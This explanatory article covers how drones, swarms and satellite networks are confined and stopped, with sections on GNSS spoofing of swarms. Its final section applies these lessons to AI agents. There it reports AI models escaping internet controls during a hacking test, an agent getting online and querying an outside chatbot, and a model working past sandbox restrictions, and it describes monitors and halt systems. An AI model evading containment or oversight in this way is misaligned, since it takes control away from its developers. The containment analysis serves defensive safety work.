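| Directive 3000.09 | Whatever commanders and operators intend | None given | Required in general terms |
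| ICRC proposal | Limits on duration, area and scale | None given | Not mentioned |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Limits on duration and scope, and a perimeter | None given | Realistic simulations, without mention of interference |

The American directive accounts for an adversary, which the mine standard does not, but it lacks the mine standard's numerical limits on failure. Combining the two approaches would be hard. A permitted failure rate of one in 1,000 makes sense when failures happen by chance, but a geofence's measured failure rate under spoofing depends on which false signals the testers send, and an enemy will look for ones they didn't try.

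A time limit is easier to test than a limit on area. Inspectors can run a sample of timers and count the failures, and jamming and spoofing can't affect a timer that receives no outside signals. The M85 submunition showed that tests must still reproduce realistic conditions, such as heat, shock and soft ground, but these conditions don't change in response to the test, as an attacker's methods can.

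Negotiators could use this difference to make a rule on area testable by requiring a weapon to stay inside its perimeter for a stated time without satellite signals and then expire. Inertial navigation error grows with time, so the permitted time would determine how wide a margin the perimeter needs. The weapon would also have to ignore satellite signals during the test, or at least recognise false ones, because a weapon that passes without signals may still follow false ones.

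Limits on loitering munitions are also generally harder to inspect than those on mines. A mine's timer and battery are physical parts, so inspectors can learn something about a depot's stock by testing a sample. An operator can change a loitering munition's time limit or perimeter in software shortly before launch, after any inspector has left. Fuel capacity limits how far the munition can fly and is harder to change unnoticed, but a long-range weapon can still have a radius of hundreds of kilometres.

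## Limits that manufacturers and network operators can impose or lift

A drone's manufacturer, or the operator of the network it communicates through, can also limit where and how it flies. Either can tighten, loosen or remove such a limit remotely, even years after the sale.

A manufacturer can build a geofence and a map of forbidden zones into its software, and issue licences that unlock a zone for a particular user. A network operator can refuse service to terminals that are not on a list, or to any terminal that is in a certain place or moving faster than a certain speed.

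| Limit | Who can change it | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone map in the product | The manufacturer, through an update | Owners of other makes, or of modified drones |
| Unlocking licence | The manufacturer, case by case | The same people |
| Terminal registration | The network operator, or a government that keeps the list | Anyone registered under a false identity, or using another link |
| Service limit by place or speed | The network operator, or a government that directs it | Machines that need no link, or have another one |

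Refusing service only cuts a drone's link. The drone then follows its lost-link fallback, so refusing service does not stop it the way a geofence can.

### How DJI turned its fence into a warning

In 2013, DJI introduced GEO, a geofencing system that kept drones out of the no-fly zones on DJI's map, although no regulator required it. A 2015 update let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves, as Fortune (2015) reported. To unlock the strictest zones, they had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. The zone around the prison in Young Harris, where the pilot injured his hand, was on DJI's map.

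In January 2024, DJI began replacing these blocks with warnings in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. DJI made the same change in the United States on January 13, 2025 (DJI, 2025), turning its no-fly zones there into "Enhanced Warning Zones" with boundaries taken from FAA data. A pilot who approaches one gets an alert but can keep flying.

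The Verge asked DJI whether the change reported in *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* also covered military bases, wildfires and the White House. DJI replied that it applied to all locations in the country. Owners received the change by connecting their flight app to the internet and accepting an update. Commercial UAV News estimates that DJI makes between 70% and 80% of the drones operating in the United States, so one company's decision removed a barrier from a large share of the country's drones.

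### The dispute over the change

DJI's most concrete argument is that its unlocking process caused delays. A pilot near an airport could get automated FAA approval immediately but still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI considers such waits unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The old zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's boundaries, so they could block lawful flights.

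The company also argues that the operator should be responsible for the flight. Its policy head, Adam Welsh, pointed out that a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from entering restricted airspace (DroneXL, 2025). However, a Cessna pilot has had far more training than most people who buy a drone, which weakens the comparison.

DJI adds that regulators had more than a decade to make geofences mandatory and chose other measures. The main one in the United States is Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier, like a number plate. Remote ID helps the police find pilots, and the risk of being found may deter careless ones, but it doesn't stop a drone from entering a restricted area.

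DJI's claim that GEO was always for education and not enforcement is harder to accept, because the company said in 2015 that its drones would by default not fly into or take off in sensitive locations. The system enforced a restriction when it required a pilot to have a licence to start the motors, even if DJI meant it mainly to educate.

Critics predicted that more amateurs would stray into no-fly zones and that malicious pilots would face fewer obstacles. Some of these critics work for companies that sell defences against drones, such as DroneShield, and so have a commercial interest in saying so. The prediction about amateurs is more convincing, because a geofence is most useful to pilots who don't know about the zone, and malicious pilots could already have bought another make of drone.

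Very light drones are a particular concern. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that models under 250 g lost the geofence and can also fly with Remote ID switched off, so they can enter restricted airspace without being blocked or identified. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, was among those who doubted the decision to remove the geofence.

Engadget gives the example of a DJI drone that damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles on January 9, 2025. That was four days before DJI removed its geofence in the United States, so the removal can't have caused the collision. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the aircraft seems to have stayed outside the area of the temporary flight restriction. A geofence around that area might therefore not have prevented the collision.

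### What incursion figures could show

DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but neither its statement nor the critics' predictions include figures. How reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on how large an increase would have to be for the authorities to notice it.

Suppose a country records 100 incursions in the year before the change and 120 in the year after. If incursions happen independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is about √(100 + 120) ≈ 15. An increase of 20 could easily be chance. The country would need about 220 incursions in the first year before a 20% rise reached two standard deviations:

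(264 − 220) / √(264 + 220) = 44 / 22 = 2

DJI's staggered schedule offers a better test. Between January and June 2024, pilots could override the zones in Germany but not in Finland. If incursions by DJI drones had risen only in countries that allowed overrides, the change would be the likely cause. The comparison would need care, because DJI started with countries whose official maps met the technical standards, and those countries may also have been better at detecting drones.

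Arrest figures are less useful, because more policing produces more arrests even if pilots behave no differently. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a Texas man who was trying to film a church in Houston faces charges for allegedly flying too close to a tournament event. His case fits the prediction about amateurs, but the authorities were cracking down on unauthorised flights at the time.

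### What Europe requires

EU product rules require geo-awareness in drones of classes C1, C2 and C3, but not in the lightest class, C0. The rules let manufacturers decide whether to add a geofence that automatically keeps the drone out of restricted airspace. A drone with a geofence must still warn its pilot, and the geofence must work smoothly with the flight controls.

EN 4709-003, a European standard published in March 2026, gives manufacturers one way to show compliance. According to iTeh Standards, it covers loading the official zones, warning the pilot about their horizontal and vertical boundaries and active hours, and reporting when the function is degraded or not working. The standard is meant to ensure satisfactory performance in conditions "normally encountered in routine aeronautical operation", so a drone can meet it without being tested against a false position.

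Since January 2026, DJI's class-labelled drones have relied only on zones published by national aviation authorities, and the company has removed its own older data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. This answers one objection to the old system, that a private company decided where people could fly. It also means that a mistake in a national map reaches every drone that uses it.

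### Starlink in 2022

A network operator has more power over a drone than a map supplier does, because it can act during the flight. The best-documented case is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's forces have relied on since 2022.

In September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order cited in a Reuters investigation (reprinted in Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble hitting their targets (Semafor, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive*,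 2025).

Daily Asian Age's version of the investigation (2025) recounts that Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. The US Department of Defense was paying for some of the help Ukraine received, but apparently could not tell the Ukrainians what had happened to the network.

The Kherson episode is separate from a better-known one in Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage there switched off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on and that Musk had refused to extend it for an attack on the Russian fleet. Either way, a drone there would have no coverage, but its crew can plan around a boundary that exists before the mission. A similar boundary still applied in 2026, when PBS reported that Starlink did not operate over Russian territory and that President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted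 Musk to reconsider.

### Keeping Russian drones off the network

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but reports in 2024 described Russian troops in occupied Ukraine using terminals obtained through third countries under front men's names. By the end of 2025, Russia was attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* quotes a source who said their numbers became significant in January 2026.

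On January 25, Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia might be using Starlink on its Shahed attack drones. SpaceX and Ukraine responded within days, and on February 1 Musk said the unauthorised use had stopped. One measure was a speed limit of around 75 km/h, according to the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, cited by The Record. Russian strike drones usually fly faster, so their operators would lose live control. Ukraine then introduced a whitelist that allows only authorised terminals to operate in the country (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Countering russian drones*).

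The speed limit can distinguish a drone from a terminal in a trench, but not a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one. The whitelist can distinguish between the two sides, but only if every legitimate user has registered and nobody on the list is acting for the enemy. Ukraine was using about 30,000 Starlink systems, so if 1% had been left unregistered, 300 terminals would have lost service.

As a precaution, even authorised users' terminals were to work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to the ministry's instructions in Censor.net's *Starlink registration*. A vehicle on an open road could lose its connection. Ukrainian military terminals kept working because they had access to the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's service for military and government customers, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

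Ukraine said the Starlink restrictions had slowed Russian drone attacks, and Russian military bloggers worried about losing internet access along the front (Tech Newsday, *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks*). Ukraine had an interest in reporting success, but the bloggers had no obvious reason to invent a problem for their own side. A Shahed can still fly to fixed coordinates without a link, so Russia mainly lost the ability to steer by live video and hit moving targets.

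### The speed caps of October and November 2026

Eight months later, Ukraine lost its exemption. On the morning of October 14, its military command reported that drones with Starshield terminals were losing connection above 160 km/h. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says the restriction came without warning.

| Date in 2026 | What Ukrainian users reported |
|---|---|
| October 14 | Connections fail above 160 km/h |
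| October 15 | The threshold falls to 60–80 km/h, according to Meduza |
| October 16 | The threshold rises again |
| October 24 | Connections are stable above 400 km/h |
| November 12 | The cap of about 160 km/h is back |
| November 27 | The cap applies over Russian-occupied territory |

The October 24 entry comes from an official statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), and the November 12 entry from *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). The early figures are less certain. A person in the ministry told Reuters on October 15 that terminals worked at up to 160 km/h, but this doesn't match Meduza's account of that day. Ukraine's forces had to work out the limit from the connections they lost.

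*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Starshield speed cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A 200 km flight takes about 38 minutes at 320 km/h and 75 minutes at 160 km/h, so Russian air defences have twice as long to shoot the drone down. This is consistent with *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), in which two Ukrainian military sources said that some missions suffered extremely high losses and that the military cancelled others.

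Zelensky said the cap also weakened air defence, because interceptor drones lose contact with their operators above 100 mph and can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. But a Ukrainian corps commander said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more.

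These accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. If the cap applies only over occupied territory, as one of Myronyshena's sources said, it should not slow interceptors defending substations elsewhere in Ukraine. The area the cap covers may have changed during November, or one account may be wrong. Outsiders can't check because neither SpaceX nor the US government has published the terms of the limit.

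### Who gave the order

Reuters reported that the October order came from inside the White House, citing two US officials and a Western official (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). At the time, President Donald Trump was blaming Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high fuel prices and pressing Ukraine to stop them. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. The White House didn't answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had made one.

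Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president would decide on any limit. He also accused Ukraine of violating the civilian service's terms by using it for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed that "loophole". According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied in November that there were any restrictions and blamed a technical issue.

Ukraine therefore could not be sure whether it was dealing with a policy or a fault, or whom to ask to reverse it. An operator with a kill switch knows who pressed it, but the people affected by a supplier's limit may never find out who imposed it. Until they do, they can't tell whether to negotiate or repair their equipment.

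The order also applied to all the affected drones at once. A military that buys ten types of drone but connects them all through Starshield is exposed to a common-cause failure. The limit can also change while a drone is in the air, so a crew that planned a flight at 300 km/h in the morning might find at noon that the link fails at 160 km/h.

### Builders, modifiers and customers who leave

A supplier's limit works only on people who depend on the supplier and use its product as sold. Someone who builds a drone from parts does not rely on DJI's maps, and a drone that follows a stored route does not need a Starlink terminal. Owners also modify products to remove limits. In October 2026, DJI warned about a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off remote identification, according to *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote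 aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026). This weakens DJI's argument that identification can replace geofencing, because the same app disables both.

A limit in the network is harder for a drone's owner to remove, because the network operator blocks service using equipment the owner doesn't have. The February measures could therefore work against an army that had obtained its terminals illegally. For the same reason, Ukraine could do little in October except call Washington.

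Imposing such a limit gives customers a reason to switch suppliers. Militarnyi describes Ukraine looking for alternatives within days of the first cap, and Meduza argued that Ukrainian commanders should consider finding a replacement. A second network would protect Ukraine from one supplier's decision only if drones could switch to it in flight and the same government did not control both networks. If Ukraine finds such a network, Washington will no longer be able to slow Ukrainian drones this way, even if other countries want it to.

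## Confining and stopping swarms

The Starshield speed cap affected many drones at once because it was imposed in the network they shared. Stopping a swarm through the drones themselves is harder, because every drone has to receive the order and obey it. A boundary has a similar problem, since one drone with the wrong coordinates can leave the area while the others stay inside.

### How an order reaches the group

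In a typical drone show, a ground computer sends orders directly to all the drones. One broadcast can reach the whole swarm at once, but every order depends on the same transmitter. Confirming that every drone received an order takes longer than sending it. If 500 drones share a radio channel and each reply occupies it for 10 milliseconds, the operator waits five seconds for all the replies. In that time, a drone that missed the order and is flying at 10 m/s travels 50 m.

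The members can also pass an order from neighbour to neighbour, which carries it behind hills and beyond the transmitter's range. If four neighbours each send a drone the order, and each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, all four fail once in 10,000 times. But a jammer close to the drone can block all four at once. Relaying also takes time, and if each step takes a tenth of a second, drones ten steps away stop a second after the first ones and may run into them.

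Operators usually load a boundary onto each drone before take-off. Each drone then checks its own position, so the fence still works if the radio fails. This protection is weaker if only the leader checks the fence and the other drones keep a fixed distance from it. A drone 50 m to one side of the leader can be 10 m outside the boundary while the leader is still 40 m inside it.

### The chance that every drone obeys

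A failure rate that is acceptable for one drone can be far too high for a swarm. If each drone in a swarm of 500 obeys with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all obey is p⁵⁰⁰.

| Each drone obeys | Expected number that disobey | Chance that all 500 obey |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99.998% | 0.01 | 99% |

For a 99% chance that the whole swarm stops, each drone can fail to obey only about one stop order in 50,000. That is 50 times stricter than the standard for rocket termination systems, which allows one failure in 1,000.

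The result is different if the failures have a common cause. Suppose each drone still fails to stop once in 100 orders, but only because the shared transmitter fails. The average is still five failures per order, but they now come all at once, with the entire swarm of 500 flying on after one order in 100. The operator is therefore much more likely to stop every drone on a given order than if the drones failed independently.

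Giving more drones the power to stop the swarm makes needless stops more likely. If any of the 500 drones can halt the others when it detects a fault, and each independently gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, about 39% of flights end early because of a false alarm. Requiring several drones to agree prevents most of these stops, but the swarm then keeps flying when only one drone detects a real danger.

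### When some drones miss an order

Most public evidence about sending orders to large groups of drones comes from drone shows. In a brief entry based largely on information reported to it, the AAIB (2025) describes a test flight in London on August 15, 2025, in which 17 of 700 drones missed the order to start the show. The operator sent the order again, so they started late. During the show, 16 drones collided and fell into the safety zone. Judging from the drones' logs, poor radio conditions had blocked the first order, although the operator had assessed conditions as good and earlier test flights had succeeded.

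The start order had reached almost 98% of the swarm. Repeating it did harm because drones that received "start now" late started later than the rest. The operator planned to use an automatic start timer and a larger antenna in future. An order to hold position is safer to repeat, because a drone that is already holding doesn't have to change what it is doing. But a drone that receives the order late can still hit one that has already stopped in its path.

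An emergency hold command worked near Bath in May 2023, when several of 638 drones left formation while returning from a practice show. The AAIB (2024) reports that all of them held their positions after the pilot sent the command. He then sent them back to their places, but the same drones strayed again as the swarm descended. He landed the swarm in order of altitude because he was concerned about the batteries. The operator traced the problem to flat batteries in a controller unit, which the hold command could not fix. All the drones stayed inside the geofence.

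In Melbourne two months later, holding position was not enough. Soon after 500 drones took off, they met wind stronger than their published limit, without the pilot realising. Drones collided and several crossed the geofence. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold and tried to bring back the worst-affected drones one by one, according to Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB, 2025). While many were holding, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400, most of which came down in the harbour. In all, 427 were lost. A hold order works only if the drones can stay where they are, and wind too strong for one drone is also too strong for others of the same model nearby.

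An onboard geofence works without a command from the ground, but it can still act too late. In Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed to 196 m, outside its geofence, and its motors cut automatically. It landed 50 m beyond the edge of a safety area that extended 60 m around the show (AAIB, 2025). The operator and manufacturers concluded that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had made the drone's position and height estimates wrong. The software calculated that the drone was descending, so it added thrust. The other 539 drones did not have the fault, so checking the drone's position against the rest of the swarm might have exposed it sooner.

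Drones also fell near spectators at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quotes a witness who thought the drones were well outside their flying zones. His impression is a reason to examine the geofence, but it doesn't establish that the geofence failed.

### Orlando

The most serious of these accidents began before take-off. On December 21, 2024, the company Sky Elements prepared 500 drones, each weighing about 1 kg, for a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. About five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi connection and restarted the whole fleet, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. They then removed two drones that still had a fault, and the rest showed as ready.

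But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they moved into their first formation. About 48 were affected, nearly a tenth of the swarm. One flew towards the audience, and a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

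The show was also rotated by 7°. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the pivot by

2r × sin(θ/2)

A 7° rotation moves a point on the fence 100 m from the centre of rotation by about 12 m. The rotation brought the fence too close to the audience, and a fence setting of 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m reduced the safety area further.

The fence was rotated along with the routes, so a drone could follow its misplaced route exactly without crossing the boundary. The crew might have caught the error by comparing the drones' measured positions on the ground with the launch grid in the software.

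The NTSB published its final conclusions in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the show's centre was about 5 m out of position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. WDBO puts the shift towards the spectators at about 18 m, which is roughly what the rotation and the 5 m error would produce together if both moved the show in the same direction.

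Sky Elements had reduced its standard fence setting from 5 m to 1 m only 12 days before the show, and the pilot had not updated the laptop. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. Software could do part of this check by blocking the launch until every drone confirms it has the same version of the plan and the fence. This would catch a missing file, but not a wrong heading sent to every drone.

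After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because he judged that safer than pausing it. He cited the steps needed to pause, the difficulty of recovering drones in the air and their planned flight paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed normally, though this doesn't prove that a pause would have been worse. His reasoning is plausible because drones that stop halfway between formations need new routes to the ground that don't cross. A designer could plan these routes in advance for several points in the show.

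Sky Elements has since added setup time, a pre-launch check by a senior pilot and more training. These measures make a faulty launch less likely, but they don't make it safer to stop a show that is already going wrong.

### Divided networks

Distance, terrain or jamming can split a swarm into groups that cannot communicate with each other. A stop order then reaches only the groups still connected to the controller. As with any lost link, the isolated drones cannot detect whether the controller has ordered a stop. If they continue, they may fly into the drones that stopped.

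Some networks choose a new leader when the old one stops responding. In a divided swarm, this can produce two leaders that give conflicting orders. A majority rule prevents this by letting a group from a swarm of 100 continue only if it has at least 51 members, since two separate groups can't both have that many. But if the swarm splits into groups of 40, 35 and 25, all of them have to stop. An attacker could therefore stop the whole swarm by dividing it, and an army that expects to lose half its drones would not accept the rule.

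Time-limited permission, which the controller must keep renewing, can stop an isolated group of drones just as it can stop a single drone. In a swarm, the drones' clocks must also agree, or some will stop while their neighbours are still moving.

### Members that send false reports

A faulty or captured drone can give the others a false position, forge an order, refuse to pass one on, or falsely confirm that it has stopped. Engineers call a member that may do any of these things "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The paper proves that if members can't sign their messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f are traitors. A swarm of ten drones can therefore tolerate up to three Byzantine members.

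Stopping a swarm is easier if a trustworthy controller signs the order. A hostile drone can't forge the signature, so it can only block the message. If f drones are hostile, the order must travel by f + 1 routes that share no drones, because at least one route is then free of hostile drones. Without signatures, it must travel by 2f + 1 routes, so that genuine copies outnumber false ones. With two hostile drones, the order needs three routes if it is signed and five if it isn't. Signatures can't stop a hostile drone from ignoring an order it receives.

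One wrong report can mislead drones that average their estimates to agree on a shared value, such as a heading or a meeting point. In a group of ten, a report that is wrong by 1,000 m moves the average by 100 m. In a method that LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013, each drone discards the most extreme values from its neighbours before averaging the rest. This works if each drone has few enough hostile neighbours and the network has enough connections.

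A robot that has partly failed can disrupt a swarm more than one that has failed completely. Bjerknes and Winfield studied groups of small robots moving together towards a beacon. They found that a robot with failed motors but working sensors and signals could hold the others back, because they still treated it as part of the group. They treated a robot that had failed completely as an obstacle and avoided it. A drone that can no longer steer should therefore stop influencing the rest of its swarm.

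False positions are easier to detect if the drones can measure their distances from each other by radio. If two drones report positions 50 m apart but measure a distance of 20 m, at least one position is wrong, and measurements from other drones can help identify which. Because this check only compares the drones with each other, it can't detect an error they all share.

### When every position is wrong by the same amount

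Two researchers at Jeonbuk National University in South Korea examined the case in which all the errors are the same. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, published in August 2026, a spoofer slowly shifts every drone's reported position by the same offset. If drone i is really at xᵢ and reports xᵢ + b, the difference between two reported positions is

(xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ

The offset b cancels out of the distances between drones, so the reported distances all match the measured ones. A detector that uses only those distances will miss the shift, however large it becomes and however many drones are added.

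The team reproduced a published detector of this kind and ran it on 60 simulated attacks, of which it flagged one (1.7%). The detector was set to allow false alarms in 5% of normal flights, so its alarms were not a useful sign of an attack.

To recover the true positions, the team gave some drones a reference that did not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known positions. The method has three steps:

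1. The drones measure the distances between them, which gives the shape of the swarm but not its location or orientation.
2. The drones with references work out their own positions.
3. Software fits the shape onto those positions, which gives a location for every drone, including those without a reference.

One trustworthy reference is enough to reveal a shift shared by the whole swarm. A second determines the swarm's orientation, and a third, out of line with the first two, rules out a mirror image of the formation. In simulations of eight drones, four of which had references, the satellite positions drifted by about 10 m. The method located the drones without references to a median error of 0.39 m, while the autopilots' built-in alarms did not go off.

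An attacker could then target the references. In a separate set of simulations, the median error was 0.31 m when a quarter of the references were false, but 2.27 m when half were, because the software needs a majority of the references to be correct. To tolerate f false references, the method needs at least 2f + 1 or f + 3 references, whichever is greater, so one false reference requires four and three require seven. Detection also collapsed when references shared an error, as cameras might if they all used the same faulty map. The simulated camera was accurate only within about 4 m of the point where its landmarks were fully in view, a severe limit for a swarm that covers a large area.

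The team also tested a monitor that compared each drone's satellite position with its motion sensors. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each of four drift speeds between 2 and 20 cm/s. At 0.25 and 0.5 cm/s it detected only one attack in ten, the same as its false alarm rate in normal runs. Because the monitor can't determine a drone's true position, it could help to confine a swarm that can safely land on the spot, but not one that has to fly home first.

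All of these results come from simulations, without real radio signals or aircraft. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026), a November follow-up by the same researchers, explains that a perfectly equal shift is also idealised, because no realistic spoofer can produce one for a whole swarm. Satellites are so far away that their signals reach every drone from almost the same direction. A spoofer's transmitters are much closer, so their signals arrive at slightly different angles, which leaves small timing differences across the formation. In the paper's example of a swarm 90 m wide, these differences correspond to 20 to 40 cm of distance.

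The drones can look for this trace with their ordinary receivers by combining their raw measurements. In simulations with 16 drones in straight flight, the new test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods. An earlier countermeasure detected it in at most 5%. If the periods were independent, the new test's chance of detecting the attack within a minute would range from about 57% to more than 99%. With more precise receivers, the test detected the attack in every period while the formation was turning. Like the motion monitor, the test raises an alarm but doesn't give the true position.

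The follow-up reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Checking distances alone still can't reveal a shift common to all the drones, and a designer who relies on the new test has to show that it also works with real receivers, whose errors may be less regular than the simulated ones.

### Stopping swarms in war

Military swarms used so far have been much smaller than drone shows. A Ukrainian officer told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used swarm software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. If each of three drones independently obeys a stop order with probability 0.99, all three obey about 97% of the time. Jamming is a bigger obstacle than these individual failures because it can block the order to all three at once.

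Public trials have mostly tested ways to stop a swarm from outside. The British Ministry of Defence announced in April 2025 that a weapon using high-power radio waves had defeated more than 100 drones over a series of trials. That August, the American company Epirus reported that its microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones at once at a demonstration in Indiana. Both organisations had an interest in their weapon's success, and trials on a range are weak evidence of how often either weapon would work in battle.

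Weapons that emit electromagnetic pulses disrupt or damage the drones' electronics, so they work even if the swarm can't receive an order or won't accept one. They exploit a common-cause failure, since drones of the same design are likely to be vulnerable to the same pulse. But the swarm has to come within range, and the disabled drones fall wherever they are, possibly with live warheads.

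## What these failures suggest about containing AI agents

Companies that develop AI agents also have to confine and stop them, and they use limits much like those on drones. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. It might write and run programs, search the web or send messages. The table pairs each limit on a drone with its nearest equivalent for an agent.

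| Limit on a drone | Equivalent for an AI agent | How both can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | A network boundary around the computers the agent uses | A gap or an outdated setting leaves a way out |
| Satellite position | Information about the task, the user and the surroundings | False information makes a forbidden action look permitted |
| Radio link | Monitoring of what the agent does | The machine carries on unobserved |
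| Kill switch | An order to halt the model's output | The order comes too late or has no effect |
| Timer or battery | Passwords and access keys that expire | Someone extends the limit, or the machine finds another source |
| Swarm controls | Controls on many running copies of a model | Some copies miss the order, or all of them share a flaw |

### Two escapes at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published an unusual amount about how its own limits on AI models have failed. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

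In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and set a deadline for dealing with alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff had to show within 30 minutes that an alert was false or pause the run immediately.

On September 20, an agent in a training environment that should have been offline gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit announced in August.

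Detection therefore worked, but the system failed between the alert and the stop. As with the kill switch at Goodwood, nobody found the fault until someone needed the switch.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The pause also covered running these models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company wanted to validate its fixes and run more adversarial tests before resuming. It decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model involved.

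### The network boundary

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the safeguards that followed. The company now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three barriers around each training job. A sandbox restricts what the agent may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. After the September escape, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers.

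A network boundary can block every connection that isn't on a list, whatever the agent reports about itself. In this respect it works more like a tether than a geofence, which a false position can defeat. Its weak points are the permitted connections, since even an offline cluster needs some way to receive software and data.

Adding barriers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. One administrator's mistake, for example, might disable every barrier at once. If each barrier fails once in 100 attempts and a tenth of those failures come from such a shared cause, adding a third barrier to two lowers the rate at which they all fail together only from about 11 to 10 in 10,000. Removing the shared cause would help more.

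OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or cross its containment barriers. This gives better evidence that the containment works than a period without incidents does, because the models adapt to what they find. But the evidence goes out of date when a stronger model arrives. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which a model spent an hour finding a way past a sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up. Tests with the earlier models could not show whether the sandbox would hold against a more persistent one.

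The offline rule also stops applying before a model's public release, when OpenAI's employees start using it for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. At that point OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests and on monitoring.

### The halt order

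OpenAI's system for stopping its research models is called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how an automatic stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it detects a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
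3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because these computers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

Control Room's stop switch acts on the shared computers that produce the model's output, so it does not depend on the many different programs researchers write to run their agents. A stop function inside each program would work only if every author had included it correctly.

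Control Room also refuses by default, so the models stop producing output if it breaks down or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. This is the "power to run" relay from the Goodwood discussion. It suits a data centre better than an aircraft, because a drone that loses power falls on whatever is below, while halting a training job usually wastes only time and money. However, refusal by default lets a saboteur interrupt research. It can also be unsafe outside the laboratory, for example if an agent stops halfway through changing the settings of a hospital's computer network.

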